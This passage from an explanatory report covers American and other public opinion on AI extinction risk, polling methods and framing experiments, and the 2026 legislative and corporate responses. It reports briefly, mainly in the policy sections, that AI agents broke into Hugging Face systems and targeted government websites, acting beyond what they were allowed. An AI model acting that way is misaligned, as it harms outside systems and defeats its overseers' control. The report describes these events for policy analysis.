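Voters who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. They made up 27% of all voters, and a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did. So about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The percentages are rounded, so the gap could be somewhat wider or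 might not exist at all.

Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger from AI will stay theoretical to people until they see an effect in their own lives. He compares it with abortion in the US. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, polls gave little warning of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. If he is right, AI might become a voting issue after a visible disaster, but not because of a probability estimate.

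It is also possible that many of the 27% don't believe their answer in the way they believe that rent is too high. They had nothing to lose by ticking "likely", and the question set no time frame for extinction. The alien-invasion result suggests that some people don't answer questions about the end of humanity very seriously.

Voters may also see no way to act on their worry. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party would handle AI better than the other. Voters who see no difference between candidates on AI can't use the issue to choose between them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who took part, brought up the film Terminator and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

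The Argument carried out its poll before the Hugging Face break-in and the September alarm. Later, 69% followed the news about a slowdown, but following a story takes much less concern than ranking it above the cost of living. Nobody seems to have repeated The Argument's question since.

Asking people to rank dangers also makes AI look less important. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a survey of several Western countries in which people could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In each country, 9–16% picked robots or AI, compared with 53–65% for nuclear war. The American answers, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), date from August 2025, weeks after the poll in which 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. People can be concerned about AI and still think that three other causes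 of extinction are more likely.

### Percentages and odds

When pollsters ask for a probability, the format of the question can greatly change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this alongside its 2022 tournament. College-educated members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. When the institute instead asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples of rare events for comparison, the median was about one in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 5% and about one in 15 million.

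Part of the reason is that the lowest percentage most people would think of typing, apart from zero, is 1%, so someone who believes extinction is very unlikely but possible will often choose it. Answering in odds makes one in a thousand or one in a million just as easy to give. But the examples may also have lowered people's answers, because someone who has just read the odds of a freak accident might assume, without good reason, that human extinction must be even less likely.

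Most people have probably never thought of a number for this risk, so they produce one when a survey asks for it and are influenced by how the survey presents the question. Neither 2% nor one in 30 million is therefore a reliable measure of the public's real view. Yet the choice of figure could decide what a government trying to follow public opinion does. The measure in the earlier example is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%, so the government would adopt it if it used the 2% figure, which is twenty times that threshold, and reject it if it used one in 30 million.

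Most polls use verbal scales, which avoid this problem only because they don't ask for a probability. These scales are still useful for following a trend, because any bias from the wording should stay about the same each time. YouGov's series is therefore better evidence of change over time than of how many Americans are afraid.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

The most thorough experiments so far tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published the three preregistered experiments in 2025, with a total of 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits.

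People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants overall were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The autumn polls are at least partly consistent with this, since 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

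This is good evidence that warnings of extinction can raise worry, and that they don't make people forget about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about whether the warnings draw attention away from other dangers. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately after participants read the headlines. YouGov's series fell by ten points during a period full of such headlines, so the effect may fade quickly.

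The 2023 statement on extinction has been tested less rigorously. In a poll of Americans within days of its release, nearly six in ten agreed with it and about a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed may already have thought that preventing extinction was a sensible priority. To know whether the statement changed anyone's mind, pollsters would need a similar group who hadn't read it. Even that comparison wouldn't measure the effect of an estimate, because the statement contains no number.

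YouGov did run a randomised test in its second poll of April 2023, using the technology leaders' letter. It split the respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause:

| What people read before answering | Support a pause | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | 57% | 22% |
| The leaders' call for a pause and their fears of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

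Neither the warning nor the reply made a clear difference. With about 330 people in each group, though, YouGov could have detected only effects of at least seven or eight points. The experiment is unusual because some participants saw both sides of a dispute between experts, as newspaper readers often do. But neither side gave a probability.

The largest reported effect comes from the 2026 Harvard event on AI risk, which also had the weakest design. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50% beforehand to 70% afterwards. The organisers had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend. After listening to the speakers, participants may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. They picked from a set of ranges, so the median could move only in large steps, and a few people changing their answer might have been enough to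 shift it by 20 points. The result shows that a willing audience can report much higher estimates after a discussion, but not how a headline affects people who weren't looking for news about AI risk.

No published experiment appears to have shown people competing estimates of AI risk and measured what they believed afterwards. Field's 2025 survey tested different texts on experts but did not vary a number, and the studies of insurers and lotteries used risks with much better data. So nobody knows whether a reader who sees 10% next to the superforecasters' 0.38% ends up believing something close to the higher figure, as Viscusi's work on environmental hazards would suggest, or disregards both.

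Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Each of four groups would read the same article, with either no estimate, 10%, 0.38% or both figures. If 45% of people who saw no estimate were concerned, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. That is 6,400 in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers should also contact participants again a few weeks later to see whether they still remember the number.

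## Autumn 2026: what legislators and governments did

In the weeks after Hubinger's post, American politicians called for a special session of Congress, a new regulator, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. By 1 December Congress had enacted none of these, but California had new AI laws, the White House had reached a voluntary accord with six companies, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. Much of this was under way before the 10% estimate appeared, and the politicians who explained the newer measures mostly cited the break-ins or the insiders' standing.

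### What was under way before 8 September

Members of Congress were already asking about extinction in the spring. At a House roundtable on 16 April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that many of those present were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to select customers because of its apparent hacking ability.

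Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders held a public panel at the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that all four panellists said warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% were not overstated. The physicist Max Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse was probably much higher than 20%. So Sanders had heard estimates at least as high as Hubinger's minimum four months before Hubinger published his.

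Two bipartisan bills followed in July. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and on 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports, was introduced the same day. Its main authors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had developed it from a draft they released in June, so it can't have originated as a response to the break-in.

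Also in July, Senate majority leader John Thune told Reuters that a bill he was writing with Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks", according to The Indian Express. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

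California was furthest along. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The legislature had passed both bills by the end of its session in August, so they can't have been a response to the resignation.

It is harder to tell whether the Senate's inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in were a response to the alarm. Josh Hawley told Sam Altman that week that his subcommittee was investigating, and Richard Blumenthal sent Altman questions on 9 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Blumenthal's letter came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and one day after Coxon's post. The alarm may have affected when the senators acted, even though their questions were about the break-in.

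### The week of the warnings

On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, an idea Lieu and a colleague had taken to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before. By 11 September dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports a handful of Republicans among them.

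Sanders and Casar used the warnings to promote the ban they had announced five days before Coxon's post. Common Dreams quotes Sanders saying that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future, while Casar called the situation an emergency and asked Congress to pass the ban. This is symbolic use of the insiders' authority rather than Hubinger's estimate, because Sanders's argument would have been just as strong if Hubinger had said 1% or given no number.

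Opponents attacked the insiders' authority. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about extinction. Coxon said that leaving was his own decision. Cruz had also called the subject "scary stuff" on television that week. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee, partly because it would save their own staff from learning about AI.

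President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, but did worry about losing to China. Four days later he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought the warnings overstated, said the companies could "self-police", and opposed a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. Neither man offered a lower estimate of the risk. Johnson was in effect comparing it with the risk from losing that edge, which nobody had estimated.

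Sanders invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Curi (2026) reports in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Sanders cited Coxon's post in his letter and promised a discussion of "this recent incident". In *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Stan (2026) took the incident to be the break-in, but Sanders could equally have meant the resignation, and the speakers suited either subject. Nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak.

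The Senate blocked its first AI safety bill of the autumn on the same day. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models. He warned that self-improving AI could escape human control, but *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) quotes no probability from him. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul offered a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so the result doesn't show how many senators supported the bill.

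### A slowdown without a law

The companies changed their conduct more than Congress did. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Altman agreed the same day and matched the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without promising anything similar (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Amodei's 25% risk estimate had been public since 2025, so his belief in a high risk can't by itself explain why he made this appeal in September 2026.

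On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, after its agents had targeted government websites. Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. OpenAI was responding to its own systems' behavior, and had already been slowing parts of its work before Coxon resigned. Four subscribers to AI services sued over the slowdown, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating it.

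On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Participating companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

Binding rules became less likely the same day. The Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to an AI safety bill, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz's negotiations with Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the election.

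Trump may have signed the accord to be seen doing something. He is very unlikely to have signed it because he believed a 10% estimate that he had dismissed as part of a hoax. Johnson announced on 15 September, one week after the posts, that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. If the warnings of that week led to any official act, it was most likely the accord, though the agents' attacks on outside systems could have prompted the same meeting.

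### October's investigations and a leaked bill

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027.

Other agencies concentrated on incidents. On 16 October three of them published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without being told to. A week earlier the White House had told companies to disclose such incidents immediately. ASPI's *Ukraine’s drones hit three Yandex data centres* (2026), an Australian digest of technology news, describes this as a requirement, while the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) says only that the White House "called on" companies, which would leave them legally free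 to refuse.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The FTC and the states were relying on consumer protection law, so they can investigate whether a company deceived its customers without deciding how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

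In mid-October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, registered evaluators would assess the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model, but only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and could kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that its developer could no longer control. The bill would override some state laws, including California's SB 53. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

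Hubinger's estimate would probably not meet Anthropic's test, because he was worried about future superintelligence and considered the risk from current models low. At about 1% a year, his 10% amounts to an expected 82 million deaths in the first year among 8.2 billion people, more than a million times the draft's limit of 50, but a judge could still reasonably find that no existing model posed an imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, because the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work only over an "imminent catastrophic risk". If Hubinger is right, the government might have these powers for years without being able to use them against the danger he described.

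### The November election

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate from January 2027. AI seems to have mattered to voters. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question covered both subjects, some of these voters may have been angry about a data centre near their home and had no opinion on extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI concerns candidates campaigned on, and does not mention extinction.

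Bills on data centres also got votes in Congress that AI safety bills did not. In September the House passed a bill on data centres' energy costs by 417 to 3, but it failed in the Senate, where most Democrats called it toothless because states would only have to consider its standards (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). On 1 December, three months after the warnings, the House gave final approval, by 249 to 176, to a bill that would speed up permits for data centres and energy projects on federal land, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). The bill, which Trump had signalled he would sign, would make it easier for the AI industry to expand.

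The safety bills were still pending. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wanted Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the new members took office. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Its shutdown power applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to others, but the break-in began in an internal test that used an unreleased model.

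Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's summer AI bill before they lost their majority on 3 January. The select committee had widespread support in September, but by November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

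### Europe, Australia and Britain

The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", so the EU could respond without a new law. In September the EU and 20 governments adopted A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (Buza and Yönt Gökcen 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). In October the EU published the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Such standards take years to write, so this one can't have been a reaction to the alarm.

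Australian legislators received an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill in September, the same month it emerged that OpenAI's agents had targeted Australian government websites. As in the United States, the bill combined fear of losing control of AI with anger about data centres. The timing alone can't show whether the break-ins or the warnings prompted it.

Britain had relied on testing AI models rather than legislation since the Bletchley summit. According to unnamed sources cited by the Telegraph and relayed by ASPI, it briefly lost part of its ability to do so in September, when the US government ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then restored access by mid-October. Governments need access to models to gather their own evidence instead of relying on other people's estimates, and Britain's access depends on the US government.

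### Did the number cause any of it?

Most of the federal bills that politicians promoted in September were public before Hubinger's post:

| Measure | Public by | Grounds its supporters gave | Position by early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme | September 2025 | break-ins by AI agents | not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | catastrophic risk, conflicting state laws | Trahan rewriting it |
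| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | need for human control after the break-in | in committee |
| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | July 2026 | catastrophic risk | talks stalled in September |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | 3 September 2026 | the insiders' warnings | introduced, not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September 2026 | the break-in | not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | 16 September 2026 | self-improving AI escaping control | blocked in the Senate |

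None of these grounds is a probability estimate. Hawley and Blumenthal had particular reason to cite one, because their bill would have the government collect data on the likelihood of a loss of control. But when they pressed for a vote on 15 September, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger (letter quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The break-ins were better evidence for their purpose than an estimate, since senators who disagree about extinction could all accept that the agents had attacked real systems.

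There is no sign of instrumental use. No bill, accord or voluntary practice contains a rule that would have been different if Hubinger had estimated the risk at 1%. OpenAI's pause did change what the company was doing, but it followed an observed event rather than an estimate.

Conceptual use is more plausible. Some Republicans who had shown little interest in limits on AI were now talking about losing control of it, and in November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus. The clearest change to a bill's text after September was Trahan's addition of rules on AI that builds AI. Those rules address the danger Coxon had described, a race to "self-improving superintelligence". But Coxon gave no probability, and politicians could have learned everything they repeated that autumn from his post and the reports on Hugging Face.

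This doesn't prove that the number had no effect. A legislator may be frightened by "10%" and then cite a break-in because it sounds more solid. The number also kept the story in the news, and staff may have briefed their members on it without leaving a record. To isolate the number's effect, researchers would need a similar resignation that wasn't followed by an estimate. The closest examples are the departures of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, but neither came after a summer of break-ins.

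### Overdue action, company-friendly rules or only talk

People who thought regulation was overdue could point to a real gap in American protections. JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said in September that all of them were voluntary and that no agency could investigate serious AI incidents. The warnings drew attention to existing bills and, according to Solender, gave several of them "new life". But the House was about to leave for a recess until after the election, and Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving.

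There is less evidence so far for fears of rushed rules, since Congress didn't pass any. Paul's question about prescription software was a fair objection to a broad mandate, and the later bills will face it too. The Kill Switch Act partly avoids the problem by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year.

Better evidence suggests that the alarm helped the companies shape the rules. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote on 9 September that the policy window was open and that "we intend to use it". Within six weeks the companies had an accord that no court can enforce, and Anthropic was offering Congress a bill that would override stricter state laws. But Anthropic promised changes after critics read the draft, and OpenAI supported California's auditing law, which binds companies.

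The claim that the warnings changed speech more than law fits Congress best. It fits California less well, because Newsom signed 13 more AI laws on 30 September, including one that requires employers to give detailed notice when AI displaces workers. But those laws came from an older concern about jobs, and several built on an order he had issued in May. The claim fits the companies least, though only OpenAI's pause and the promises to admit outside evaluators went much beyond words.

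The new Congress may pass bills that the old one did not, but the Democrats will need Republican votes. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, and the Democrats have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.
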